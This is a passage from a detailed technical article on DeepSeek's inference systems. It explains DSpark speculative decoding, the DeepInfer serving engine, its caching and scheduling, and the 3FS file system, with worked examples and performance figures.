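| Prefill, tokens per second per card at full load | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
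| Decode, tokens per second per card at full load | 7,409 | 17,840 | 42% |
| Median time to first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |

赵 infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The prefill ratio is close to the ratio for FlashMLA alone, so the rest of the engine doesn't seem to add much to Ascend's disadvantage. The smaller gap in decode is plausible because decode depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. According to HardverFokusz.hu, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in November that Huawei's technology was about two years behind.

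Users notice the difference between Ascend cards and the rival's much less than operators do. On Ascend, each answer arrived at about 138 tokens a second, more than six times the speed DeepSeek's customers got from V3 and R1 in February 2025. A tenth of the requests waited longer than 459 milliseconds for the first token. But an operator needs about three Ascend cards to match one of the rival's in prefill. 雷峰网 cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, mainly for inference.

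The short waiting time also depends on the cache. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives an average input of 98,440 tokens, of which 97.2% were already cached. That left about 2,800 tokens to process per request. One card running at full prefill capacity would process them in a tenth of a second, compared with 3.8 seconds for the whole input without the cache.

The December release still lacks the cache storage and load balancing that DeepSeek withheld in October. It provides what DeepSeek calls offline inference, and Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that operators must also separate prefill from decode themselves. The Ascend version requires Huawei's CANN 9.3 software. It also requires host machines with Arm-type processors, according to Chu (2026) in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

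财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) concludes that Chinese companies can now use the code to run DeepSeek models of equal quality on their own Ascend cards. This is reasonable for answer quality, since the weights are the same. To match DeepSeek's speed and cost, companies would also need the missing parts of the system and customers who send as much repeated text as DeepSeek's do.

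## DSpark, June 2026: drafting several tokens at a time

Better kernels make each decode step faster, while speculative decoding reduces the number of steps by producing more than one token in each. V3 had a module for this, called multi-token prediction (MTP), and DeepSeek first served V4 with a version that predicted one token ahead. On 27 June 2026 the company published its replacement, DSpark, which drafts five tokens.

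### Why checking is cheaper than writing

A language model must generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. But if a small, fast draft model supplies five candidate tokens, the main model can process them all in a single pass, as it processes a prompt during prefill. When few users share a chip, this pass takes barely longer than an ordinary decode step, because the chip spends most of an ordinary step fetching weights.

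Suppose the answer so far ends in token D and the drafter proposes E, F, G, H and I. In one pass, the main model predicts the token that follows each of D through I, making six predictions. If it accepts E and F but rejects G, the engine discards G, H and I and puts the main model's choice in G's place, so the pass produces three tokens. If it accepts all five, its sixth prediction adds a sixth token.

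*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) showed how to do this without changing the model's output. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the acceptance rule has to preserve those probabilities. If p(x) is the main model's probability for token x and q(x) the drafter's, the engine accepts a drafted x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

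After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

In a vocabulary of two tokens, suppose the main model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, while the drafter gives each 50%. Half the time the drafter proposes A, which the engine always accepts. The other half it proposes B, which the engine accepts with probability 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%, so B appears in 30% of cases. In the remaining 20%, the engine replaces B with A, the only token whose probability is lower in the drafter than in the main model. A therefore appears 70% of the time, matching the main model's probability. For any vocabulary, if a token has probability p in the main model and q in the drafter, it appears as an accepted proposal with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q). These add up to p, so a bad drafter wastes time but doesn't make the answers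 worse.

Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind used the same idea to make Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 2 to 2.5 times faster (*Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, 2023).

### How many tokens each pass produces

Assume that every drafted token has the same chance α of acceptance, provided the model accepted those before it. With γ drafted tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

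1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

The 1 at the start is the token the main model always contributes. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, the result is (1 − 0.8⁶) / 0.2 = 3.69.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass, one drafted | Tokens per pass, five drafted | Drafted tokens wasted, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.97 | 4.03 |
| 60% | 1.60 | 2.38 | 3.62 |
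| 70% | 1.70 | 2.94 | 3.06 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 3.69 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 4.69 | 1.31 |

The main model processes six positions to produce those 3.69 tokens, so it does 6 / 3.69 = 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decoding. The user gets tokens up to 3.69 times as fast, before accounting for the time the drafter takes.

### How DSpark drafts

Some drafters, such as Eagle3, write one token at a time. Their running time grows with the length of the draft, so designers keep them small. Others, such as DFlash, predict all positions in one pass. This lets them use a deeper network, but they choose each token independently of the others. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, gives the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem". A parallel drafter may well mix the two and propose "of problem".

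Their tests on chat show both weaknesses. The main model accepted DFlash's first token 72% of the time and Eagle3's only 53%. By the end of the draft, DFlash's acceptance rate had fallen to 63% and Eagle3's had risen to 74%, counting only cases where the main model had accepted every earlier token.

DSpark starts with a parallel network like DFlash's, which gives every vocabulary entry v a base score U_k(v) at each position k. A small component called a Markov head then goes through the draft from left to right and adds a correction that depends only on the previous token:

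score_k(v) = U_k(v) + B(x_(k−1), v)

Once the drafter has chosen "of", the correction makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a full table of corrections would need 10 billion entries. DSpark approximates the table with two thin matrices that together hold about 51 million numbers. In a test with 128 conversations, the extra step lengthened each round of drafting and checking by at most 1.3%.

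When drafting seven tokens at a time, DSpark produced 27% to 31% more tokens per pass than Eagle3 and 16% to 18% more than DFlash on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. On Google's Gemma4-12B, it averaged only about 7% more than Eagle3. The kind of text mattered more than the choice of drafter. On the smallest Qwen3 model, DSpark averaged 5.57 tokens per pass in mathematics and 5.12 in code, but 3.49 in chat, where the main model rejected most of the draft.

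### Choosing which tokens to check

A second component, the confidence head, estimates the probability c_k that the main model will accept token k if it has accepted all the earlier ones. Multiplying these gives the token's chance of surviving:

a_k = c_1 · c_2 · … · c_k

The raw estimates were too optimistic, with an average error of 3% to 8%, and a correction step reduced this to about 1%. The size of the probabilities matters because a scheduler uses them to compare the drafts of all conversations in the batch. When the engine starts, it measures how many passes per second it can complete at each batch size. The scheduler then adds drafted tokens in order of their chance of survival for as long as this product rises:

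expected tokens per pass × passes per second

In an invented example, two conversations have five drafted tokens each. One is about code, with an acceptance rate of 90% per token, and the other is casual chat, with 60%. A pass takes 10 milliseconds plus 1 millisecond for each position the main model processes.

| Drafted tokens checked | Expected tokens per pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second |
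|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 12 ms | 167 |
| 5 code | 5.69 | 17 ms | 334 |
| 5 code, 2 chat | 6.65 | 19 ms | 350 |
| All 10 | 7.07 | 22 ms | 321 |

The scheduler checks seven tokens and drops the last three from the chat. If the chip were busier and each position took 5 milliseconds, it would check four tokens of code and none of the chat.

Choosing this way could distort the output. In the earlier example with A and B, suppose the scheduler checked A because it looked easy to continue, but skipped B and let the main model choose afresh. A would then appear 85% of the time instead of 70%. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by ending the search as soon as the product falls. The production version has to plan each batch before the previous one finishes, so it sets the number of checks using confidence scores from two steps earlier.

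### The June release

DeepSeek released DSpark under the MIT license, with trained drafters for V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The main models' weights stayed the same. DSpark had replaced the one-token drafter two weeks after V4's preview launch, so it had been serving customers since May.

The release also included DeepSpec, a code library for training and testing drafters. 机器之心's *刚刚，DeepSeek V4更新DSpark，推理速度提升80%* describes its three stages. The user first has the main model answer a large set of prompts and stores its internal results, then trains a drafter on them, and finally measures how many drafted tokens the main model accepts. DeepSpec includes DSpark, DFlash and Eagle3, and it supports Qwen3 and Gemma models. Even for the smallest Qwen3 model, the stored results take about 38 terabytes, and the standard scripts are written for a machine with eight GPUs.

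DeepSeek trained V4's own drafters in an internal framework. *How DSpark Speeds Up LLM Inference by Deciding What Not to Verify*, by alphasignalai, points out that DeepSpec can reproduce the offline results, but the production speed-up depends on serving-engine changes that the paper only describes. The teams behind the public engines SGLang and vLLM made such changes themselves. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) announced support in July, and vLLM (2026) added confidence-based checking in August.

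Others soon trained drafters for their own models. *Kimi-K3 DSpark* adapts DeepSpec's recipe to a model from another Chinese company, using only about 150,000 training samples because computing power was limited. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that DSpark was faster on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips than an MTP drafter that proposed three tokens. But when vLLM (2026) compared five drafting methods on AMD chips, the effect on throughput depended on the model, the workload and the length of the draft.

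DeepSeek dropped the MTP module from V4.1-Flash. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company trained DSpark after pretraining the main model, which stayed frozen during that training, and then kept updating the drafter as the main model changed. The drafter also speeds up text generation during reinforcement learning.

### What "up to 85% faster" means

The release made news for a speed-up of up to 85%, which Jiang (2026) reported the next day in *Faster AI, lower costs*. The figure is the top of a range for V4-Flash, and it compares DSpark with the one-token drafter, not with ordinary decoding. Cheng and colleagues measured both systems on live customer traffic and fitted a curve to each.

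| DSpark compared with the one-token drafter | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per user, at equal total throughput | +60% to 85% | +57% to 78% |
| Total throughput, at a moderate speed per user | +51% (80 tokens a second) | +52% (35 tokens a second) |
| Total throughput, at a high speed per user | +661% (120 tokens a second) | +406% (50 tokens a second) |

The old system could reach the speeds in the last row only with very few users at once, so almost any improvement there produces a huge percentage. The paper presents these results as evidence that DeepSeek can now offer such speeds, not as typical gains.

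"At equal total throughput" means that the number of simultaneous conversations times the speed of each stays the same. If every conversation runs 85% faster, the hardware handles 46% fewer conversations at a time. Customers get their answers sooner, but the service completes as many answers per hour as before, and each token costs DeepSeek the same.

The size of the gain is plausible. Erdil calculated that at an acceptance rate of 80%, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at a fixed cost per token and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. However, his baseline had no drafter, so it was easier to improve on than DeepSeek's.

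### Why total throughput rises less

DeepSeek gave much smaller figures when it published DeepInfer in October. Riley reports that the confidence head cut the number of drafted tokens checked per step by about 30%, and that DeepSeek estimated a throughput gain of 4% to 7% at its production load. Chinese press reports, including one from 凤凰网科技, put the gain at about 6%. All of these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them.

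The reports that give the 6% figure compare against DSpark when it always checks all five tokens. The October gain therefore comes from selective checking alone, whereas the June figures cover the whole change from a one-token drafter to DSpark.

Selective checking has a modest effect because it shortens only part of each pass. Checking 30% fewer drafted tokens reduces the positions per conversation from 6 to about 4.5. The engine could complete a third more passes per second if the time per pass were proportional to the number of positions, but reading the weights and writing the draft take as long as before. The main model would also have accepted some of the dropped tokens. In the invented example, dropping three of the ten drafted tokens raised throughput by 9%.

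How much drafting helps overall depends on how busy the chips are. The table applies Erdil's limit for an H100, about 295 tokens per step, to a five-token draft with an 80% acceptance rate, ignoring the KV cache and the overhead of drafting.

| Users in the batch | Positions per pass | Time per pass, compared with ordinary decoding | Tokens per second, compared with ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
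| 1 | 6 | 1.0× | 3.69× |
| 49 | 294 | 1.0× | 3.69× |
| 100 | 600 | 2.0× | 1.81× |
| 200 | 1,200 | 4.1× | 0.91× |
| 295 | 1,770 | 6.0× | 0.61× |

With 49 users or fewer, the drafted tokens use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. With 200 users, they compete with other users' tokens for that capacity, and checking every drafted token lowers total output. An operator who already fills the chips has little throughput to gain, while a user on a lightly loaded chip can get answers several times faster. DeepSeek had kept its old drafter to one token because fixed drafts of three or five lowered total throughput when many users were active.

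Mixture-of-experts models gain less from drafting when they serve few users at once. By Erdil's formula, if each token uses one expert in 32, six tokens use 17% of the experts, compared with 3% for one token, so a lone user's pass reads over five times as many expert weights. In a large decode group this hardly matters, because other users' tokens already use nearly all the experts.

DeepSeek's service usually runs between these extremes. Cheng and colleagues say that cache memory and the number of waiting requests often limit the batch size before computing power does. With fewer than 200 simultaneous requests for V4-Flash, the main model processes four to six positions per request, compared with two under the old drafter. In this range, a better drafter improves both speed and total throughput, which explains the 51% gain at 80 tokens a second. As the load grows, the scheduler checks fewer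 tokens, but the drafter still writes all five. When text is hard to predict, DSpark can't make up for this drafting work, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that a future version could stop drafting early.

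## DeepInfer: how the released engine works

DeepSeek published DeepInfer on 20 October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code and includes a license to the contributors' patents on it. According to the forum overview *DeepInfer*, DeepSeek says it initially built the engine mainly on vLLM and also took ideas from SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. In April 2025, DeepSeek declined to publish its private engine but described it as a fork of vLLM, so DeepInfer very probably descends from that code.

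The engine runs one model, V4.1-Flash. Riley reports that by default it loads the "1017" version, which DeepSeek had released the weekend before. 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* points out that a model with a different arrangement of experts, attention design or number format can't simply replace V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek says it will add its own future models and later performance work to DeepInfer, according to Global Times.

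The release covers offline inference, in which a Python program gives the engine a list of prompts and collects the answers. DeepSeek left out the server for customers' requests, the cache system, and the load balancing between copies of the model.

### deepseek-recipe

deepseek-recipe, which DeepSeek published on the same day, converts a customer's request, usually a list of messages and perhaps descriptions of tools the model may call, into the model's token sequence. It then converts the output back into the format the customer's program expects. 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* (2026) lists three supported interfaces: Chat Completions and Responses, which OpenAI designed, and Messages, which Anthropic designed. Programs written for those companies' models can therefore use V4.1-Flash with few changes.

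Mistakes in this conversion can make the same weights perform worse. If an operator's template puts a marker in the wrong place, the model receives a sequence unlike those in its training. DeepSeek says deepseek-recipe follows the same logic as its official API, so other companies' deployments that use it should convert requests the same way DeepSeek's own service does.

The component also has to distinguish real markers from user text that looks like them, or a customer could forge a system instruction. It splits the ordinary text into segments and encodes them in parallel, which saves time on long inputs. An operator still has to write or borrow the server that connects deepseek-recipe to the engine.

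### The model the engine serves

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026. Each of its 40 layers has 384 routed experts and a shared one, and the router picks six for every token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model's internal vectors have 5,120 numbers and each expert works with 2,304. An expert of this type has three matrices, so the experts together contain

3 × 5,120 × 2,304 × 385 × 40 ≈ 545 billion parameters

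out of 552 billion. A generated token passes through seven experts in each layer, which accounts for about 10 billion of the 16 billion parameters it uses. Attention and the other shared parts account for the rest.

#### Half the layers for the input

An input token uses only 8 billion parameters because it passes through only half the layers. In an ordinary model, each layer computes its cache entries from its own internal vectors, so every token of the prompt has to go through every layer. V4.1-Flash computes the long-range cache entries of its upper 20 layers from the output of layer 20:

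entry for upper layer l = H_20 · W_l

H_20 is the token's vector after 20 layers, and W_l is a learned matrix. DeepSeek calls the lower half of the layers the encoder and the upper half the decoder. Once a prompt token has passed through the encoder, the engine has almost everything it needs from that token to process later ones. Despite its name, the decoder also does a little work during prefill.

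#### Two kinds of cache

| | Global cache | Sliding-window cache |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | All of it | The last 128 tokens |
| Size | Grows by 890 bytes per token | Fixed |
| Number format | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers that produce it | 4 | All 40 |

The figure of 890 bytes follows from the design. A global entry has 512 four-bit numbers and a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 of them, or 288 bytes. Each entry also has a search key of 128 four-bit numbers, which takes 68 bytes with its scaling factors. Three layers in the lower half produce one entry for every two tokens, and one layer in the upper half produces an entry for every token. The other layers reuse these entries, except for the first two, which use only the window. The total is

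(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

When the model generates a token, most layers read the 128 recent tokens in their window and the 512 global entries that look most relevant. Searching the whole text for those entries in every layer would take a lot of computation, so only eight layers search. In the upper half, one layer scores every position and saves up to 16,384 candidates, and four later layers search only among these. At a million tokens, the upper half scores about 1.07 million positions instead of 5 million.

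DeepSeek calculates that generating a token takes only a quarter more computation with a million tokens of context than with 4,000. This helps the scheduler, because the time for a decode step should depend mainly on the number of tokens in the batch and much less on conversation length.

#### A lookup table with 196 billion parameters

V4.1-Flash also has a component called Engram, whose 196 billion parameters are not part of the 552 billion. It stores vectors for runs of two, three or four tokens and adds them to the model's calculation in two layers. The engine can look up a vector as soon as it has the tokens, before the layer uses it. DeepSeek therefore fetches the vectors from the host machine's ordinary memory while the GPU works on the first layer.

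LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that moving the tables out of GPU memory left room for 36% more KV cache on four GB300 chips, with about the same decode throughput.

### Preparing batch N+1 while batch N runs

The CPU has work to do around every decode step. It chooses the requests for the batch and lists where their cache entries are. After the GPU has run the model and picked the tokens, the CPU records them, updates each request's length and checks which answers are finished. If the two take turns, the GPU sits idle while the CPU works. DeepInfer's scheduler lets them work at the same time:

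taking turns: time per step = CPU time + GPU time

overlapped: time per step = the longer of the two

Some invented figures show why this matters more as kernels get faster:

| GPU time | CPU time | Step when taking turns | Step when overlapped | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2 ms | 22 ms | 20 ms | 10% |
| 5 ms | 2 ms | 7 ms | 5 ms | 40% |
| 5 ms | 6 ms | 11 ms | 6 ms | 83% |

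In the last case the GPU still waits one millisecond in every step. DeepSeek calls this component the Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler, but 雷峰网, which analyzed the published code, notes that the name describes a goal. The overhead disappears only if the CPU finishes before the GPU. SGLang introduced a scheduler of the same name in December 2024, so this is probably one of the ideas DeepSeek took from it.

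While the GPU runs batch N, the CPU processes the results of batch N−1 and prepares batch N+1. The CPU can also queue some of the next batch's operations on the GPU ahead of time. Signals in the queue, which Nvidia calls events, ensure that each operation starts only after those it depends on have finished. For each step, the engine records the batch, the scheduler's decisions and the tokens the model generated, so the CPU can process the results later. When no requests remain, a final "flush" collects any outstanding results.

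#### A request with 1,000 cached tokens

The CPU has to plan batch N+1 before the results of batch N are available. This is harder with DSpark than with ordinary decoding because the number of new tokens per request varies instead of always being one.

雷峰网 gives the example of a request with 1,000 tokens in its cache and three drafted tokens to check. In step N the main model processes the newest token, which isn't in the cache yet, and the three drafts after it. It writes cache entries for all four, at positions 1,001 to 1,004. How many of them remain valid depends on how many drafts it accepts:

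| Drafts accepted | Valid cache length | Position of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 1,002 |
| 1 | 1,002 | 1,003 |
| 2 | 1,003 | 1,004 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 1,005 |

A wrong guess about how many tokens were accepted would corrupt the answer. If the engine assumed three were accepted when only two were, attention in the next step would read a rejected token's entry, and the next token would get the wrong position.

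DeepInfer separates the memory it reserves for a request from the length it uses. The CPU reserves enough memory for the longest the request could be. To do this, it counts the tokens "in flight", which are those it has sent to the GPU but whose results it hasn't yet processed, and adds them to the request's length when it checks for space. In the example, it would assume 1,004 tokens after step N. If step N+1 also checks three drafts, it needs room for 1,008. The GPU therefore never runs out of cache space in the middle of a step, though a few reserved places may stay empty.

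The actual length comes from the GPU. Before attention starts in step N+1, a small kernel reads the number of accepted drafts from GPU memory and corrects the request's lengths. If the model accepted two drafts, the kernel sets the valid cache length to 1,003. The CPU doesn't take part, so nothing has to wait for data to move between the two processors. This also works with the recorded sequences of GPU operations that engines replay during decode. The recording has a fixed maximum size, and the corrected lengths determine how much of it contains real work.

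#### Requests that move, end or pause

The kernel also has to find each request's result from the previous batch, where the request may have had a different position. Suppose batch N contains requests A, B, C and D, and batch N+1 contains A, C, D and a new request E, so C moves from third to second. DeepInfer gives the GPU a map from each position in the new batch to the corresponding position in the old one, with a special mark for E, which has no earlier result.

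B left because its answer ended in step N−1. The CPU plans batches ahead, so B was already in batch N when the CPU detected this. The GPU therefore processed the finished request for one extra step, which wasted a little work.

It also makes freeing memory immediately dangerous. When the CPU detects that B has ended, the GPU may still be reading B's cache for batch N. If the engine gave that memory to E at once, the two requests could overwrite each other's data. DeepInfer puts B's resources in a queue and releases them at a set point in a later step. If the GPU is copying a request's data, the engine first waits for the signal that the copy is complete.

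The engine sometimes removes an unfinished request from the batch, for example when memory is short, and resumes it later. Results from steps it had already sent to the GPU can still arrive after the removal. The engine must not apply these results as usual, or the request would resume with the wrong length.

### Voting on prefill or decode

The chips in an expert-parallel group exchange tokens at every layer, so they must all run prefill or all run decode at any one time. DeepSeek's service uses separate groups, with 2 to 8 chips for prefill and 64 to 128 for decode. DeepInfer can also run both phases on one group, which requires coordinating when the chips switch. The single-group option matters most to users outside DeepSeek, who would otherwise have to build the separation themselves.

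The group decides by a vote, which follows one of two rules:

| Rule | When the group switches to prefill | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | Every chip has a prompt ready to process | No chip runs an empty step | New requests may wait a long time |
| ANY | At least one chip has a prompt waiting | New requests start sooner | Chips without a prompt lose decode time |

Each rule has its own minimum interval between switches, so that a steady trickle of requests can't interrupt decode constantly.

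A chip may be unable to process a prompt that is waiting for it. Suppose chips 1 and 2 in a group of four have prompts waiting. Under the ANY rule, the group provisionally chooses prefill, and each chip then tries to schedule its work. Chip 1's cache is full, but chip 2 has room. A second check confirms that at least one chip has real work, so the group goes ahead with prefill. Chip 2 processes its prompt, and the other three must run an empty prefill step because they hold experts that chip 2's tokens need. If chip 2 had also lacked space, all four would have gone back to decode.

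With overlapped scheduling, some of this coordination can run over a separate connection between the CPUs, so it doesn't interfere with the GPUs. DeepInfer also balances the experts within a group.

### Rebuilding the window from 128 tokens

The global cache is small enough for DeepSeek to store for a long time, but a copy of the sliding-window cache for the lower 20 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes (20 layers × 128 tokens × 512 bytes). That is as much as the global cache for nearly 1,500 tokens of text. With V4, DeepSeek saved such a copy at the end of every prompt and every answer. These copies accumulated in conversations with many short turns and took up nearly half of the long-term cache storage.

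Yet they were useful only for minutes, until the customer sent the next message. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps them only briefly, in ordinary memory. 华尔街见闻 reports that they last about 180 seconds and that more than 98% of lookups still find one. DeepSeek developed SWA (sliding-window attention) Bounded Replay for the lookups that fail.

#### Why 128 tokens aren't quite enough

Rebuilding the window exactly takes far more than 128 tokens. In one layer, a token draws on itself and the 127 tokens before it. But the vectors of those tokens already contain information from the tokens before them, which came from the layer below. The reach grows by about 128 tokens with every layer, so the lower 20 layers would need the last

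20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens

Bounded replay recomputes only the last 128 and ignores what came before them in the window. If the replay starts at position s and the window has W tokens, a token at position i sees, through the window, the positions from

max(s, i − W + 1) to i

Suppose the engine has stored the global cache for a text of 10,000 tokens but has lost the window. The replay starts at position 9,873. Through the window, that token can attend only to itself, token 9,900 can attend to 28 positions, and token 10,000 can attend to the full 128. All of them can still attend to the earlier text through the global cache, which the replay leaves unchanged, but they lose the fine detail of that text close to where the replay starts.

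The rebuilt vectors are therefore slightly wrong, and so are the cache entries of any new text that builds on them. DeepSeek says this barely affected answer quality in its experiments.

#### How it nearly halves prefill

Bounded replay has a second use, which applies to every request, including those whose window is still in memory. Prompt tokens skip the upper 20 layers, but each of these layers needs its own window before the model can generate the answer. DeepSeek never stores these windows. An exact reconstruction would run the last 2,560 tokens through all 20 layers, while bounded replay runs only the last 128.

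The table measures work as the number of times a token passes through a layer. These counts apply when the rest of the conversation is already in the cache.

| New tokens in the prompt | All 40 layers | Lower half plus exact upper window | Lower half plus bounded replay | Saving with bounded replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20,000 | at least 61,200 | 12,560 | 37% |
| 2,800 | 112,000 | 107,200 | 58,560 | 48% |
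| 100,000 | 4,000,000 | 2,051,200 | 2,002,560 | 50% |

For a long new document, either method halves the work. But coding agents mostly add a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to a long conversation, and the requests in DeepSeek's Ascend figures averaged about 2,800 new tokens. With the exact method, the two-part design would save almost no work on a request of that size. For 500 new tokens, it would take three times as much work as running every layer on the new text.

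In the SGLang team's own version, replay in the upper layers raised prefill throughput by a factor of 1.56 on eight H200 chips and 1.37 on four GB300s, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. If prefill time depended only on the number of layers run, the factor would be about 1.9, because SGLang runs 21 of the 40 layers on the whole prompt. The smaller gains suggest that part of the time goes to work that replay doesn't reduce.

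LMSYS reports that the model scored the same with and without replay on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 453 of 480 answers correct each time. This is weak evidence for long conversations because AIME problems are only a few sentences long, so there is little earlier text for the replay to leave out. DeepSeek bases its own assurance about quality on broader experience, and it simulated the upper replay during the last phase of training so that the model could adapt to it. Operators who serve long documents would still benefit from testing the effect on quality. SGLang leaves both kinds of replay off by default.

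### The same answer every time

A model that always picks the most likely token should give the same answer to the same question. In practice the answers often differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) begins with a common explanation, that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its processors happen to finish. Order does matter, because a computer rounds after each addition. With three significant digits,

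(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010

The lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Even if every kernel in a model's forward pass is this repeatable, the service can still be unpredictable to its users.

The reason is that a user's request shares a batch with other people's requests, which the user can't control. Kernels divide their work differently for batches of different sizes. FlashMLA, for example, splits the reading of cached text among the chip's processors according to the lengths of all the conversations in the batch. The same conversation may be processed in two pieces one time and three the next, and the partial sums then round differently.

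The differences are tiny, but some steps in V4.1-Flash amplify them. The router chooses six experts out of 384 and the search chooses 512 entries, so a change in the last digit can swap one expert or entry for another. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can also change which one is chosen. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may differ too.

A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by dividing the work and adding the numbers in the same way for every batch. This makes it somewhat slower, since it can't adapt to each batch. SGLang uses a fixed order for one group of calculations in V4.1-Flash to avoid the same problem. DeepInfer offers batch-invariant inference. If the engine picks tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, identical answers also require deterministic sampling.

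Bounded replay can undermine this repeatability. After the lower window has been lost, the rebuilt values depend on where the cached part of the text ends. Two identical requests can therefore get slightly different results if different amounts of their text are cached, even with batch-invariant kernels. Anyone who needs exact repeatability would also have to control the cache state or switch off replay in the lower layers.

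Most customers won't notice such differences, but they matter to researchers, who can't easily tell whether a software change caused a different answer unless output is repeatable. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates answers and another calculates how to adjust the weights, and the two should assign the same probabilities to each token. LMSYS tested this for V4.1-Flash with SGLang and its training software, Miles, and found that the probabilities differed by about 2% on average. The gap stayed small over 80 training steps, though the test doesn't show what caused it.

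### Answers in a required format

Programs that call a model often need its answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a list of named fields. DeepInfer's structured output lets the caller specify that form with a JSON Schema (a standard description of the fields and their types) or a regular expression (a pattern for text).

Engines usually enforce such a format by blocking tokens that would break it. At each step the engine works out which tokens the format allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

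new p(x) = p(x) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a field called "paid" must be true or false, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "true" 30% and "false" 10%. The engine removes "yes", which leaves "true" with 75% and "false" with 25%. The answer will have the right form, but it may still be wrong about whether someone paid.

The set of allowed tokens depends on the tokens before it, which makes the feature awkward to combine with drafting and early scheduling. If DSpark drafts five tokens, the engine may need six different sets, one for each position the main model checks, and it can't compute them until it has the draft. But it doesn't need them until the main model finishes its pass, so the CPU can prepare them while the GPU is busy.

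## What DeepInfer leaves out, and the cache system built on 3FS

When DeepSeek announced DeepInfer, it spoke of "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks", according to Global Times. The published engine has an ordinary open-source license, but it is only part of the system that serves DeepSeek's customers. A company can use it to run a batch job, such as summarizing an archive of documents overnight, but can't yet use it to answer customers' requests over the internet.

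### The missing parts

The forum overview *DeepInfer* went through the published code and listed what a live service would still need:

| Missing part | What it does in a live service | What DeepSeek published instead |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Receives requests and streams the answers | deepseek-recipe, which only converts requests and answers |
| KV cache system | Stores, finds and deletes the cache for earlier text | A description, and earlier the file system underneath |
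| Orchestration of image processing, prefill and decode | Passes each request between separate groups of machines | Most of the functions the engine itself needs for this |
| Load balancing between copies of the model | Chooses a copy for each request | A description |

The code does contain one small web interface, but it is for measuring performance, and it is off by default.

DeepSeek says there are gaps in the cache and load-balancing code because both are "tightly coupled" to its internal infrastructure, Riley reports. It described their design in a question-and-answer document instead, and said it had not released the code "yet", so a later release is possible. DeepSeek promised to keep publishing code for future models and performance improvements, but didn't mention these parts.

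The explanation is more convincing for load balancing than for the cache. A balancer needs up-to-date information about every machine, which comes from DeepSeek's own cluster software. DeepSeek named that software as one of the obstacles in April 2025. The cache system also has to work with that software, but the file system it stores data on has been public since February 2025. The API server is the easiest part to replace because the public engines already have one.

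The cache is the most expensive part to do without. In DeepSeek's Ascend figures, an average request had 98,440 input tokens, of which only about 2,760 were new. An operator who kept no cache between requests would therefore need roughly 36 times as much prefill hardware for the same traffic.

### 3FS, the file system underneath

DeepSeek released the Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, on the fifth day of Open-Source Week. It had built the system for Fire-Flyer 2, a training cluster with 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. DeepSeek (2025) said it also used 3FS to look up cached text when serving V3 and R1.

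A file system keeps track of where each file is and returns its contents on request. 3FS does this for thousands of solid-state drives (SSDs) in hundreds of storage machines, and any computer in the cluster can read any file at about the same speed. Its documentation, *Fire-Flyer File System*, calls this "locality-oblivious". When 3FS holds a cache, a customer's next question can go to whichever prefill machine is free, because they can all read the stored text about equally fast.

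3FS divides files into chunks and spreads them over many drives. It keeps several copies of each chunk and arranges the machines that hold them in a chain. A write enters at the head of the chain, passes from one machine to the next, and counts as finished only when the last machine has it. Readers can then go to any copy and still get current data, so two copies can serve about twice as many readers as one. This method, called Chain Replication with Apportioned Queries (CRAQ), suits a cache well because the system writes an entry once and may read it many times.

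Separate servers handle the metadata (file names, folders and chunk locations). They store it in FoundationDB, an open-source database, and keep none of it themselves, so if one server fails, another can take over. The data itself travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between the memories of two machines without their processors copying it.

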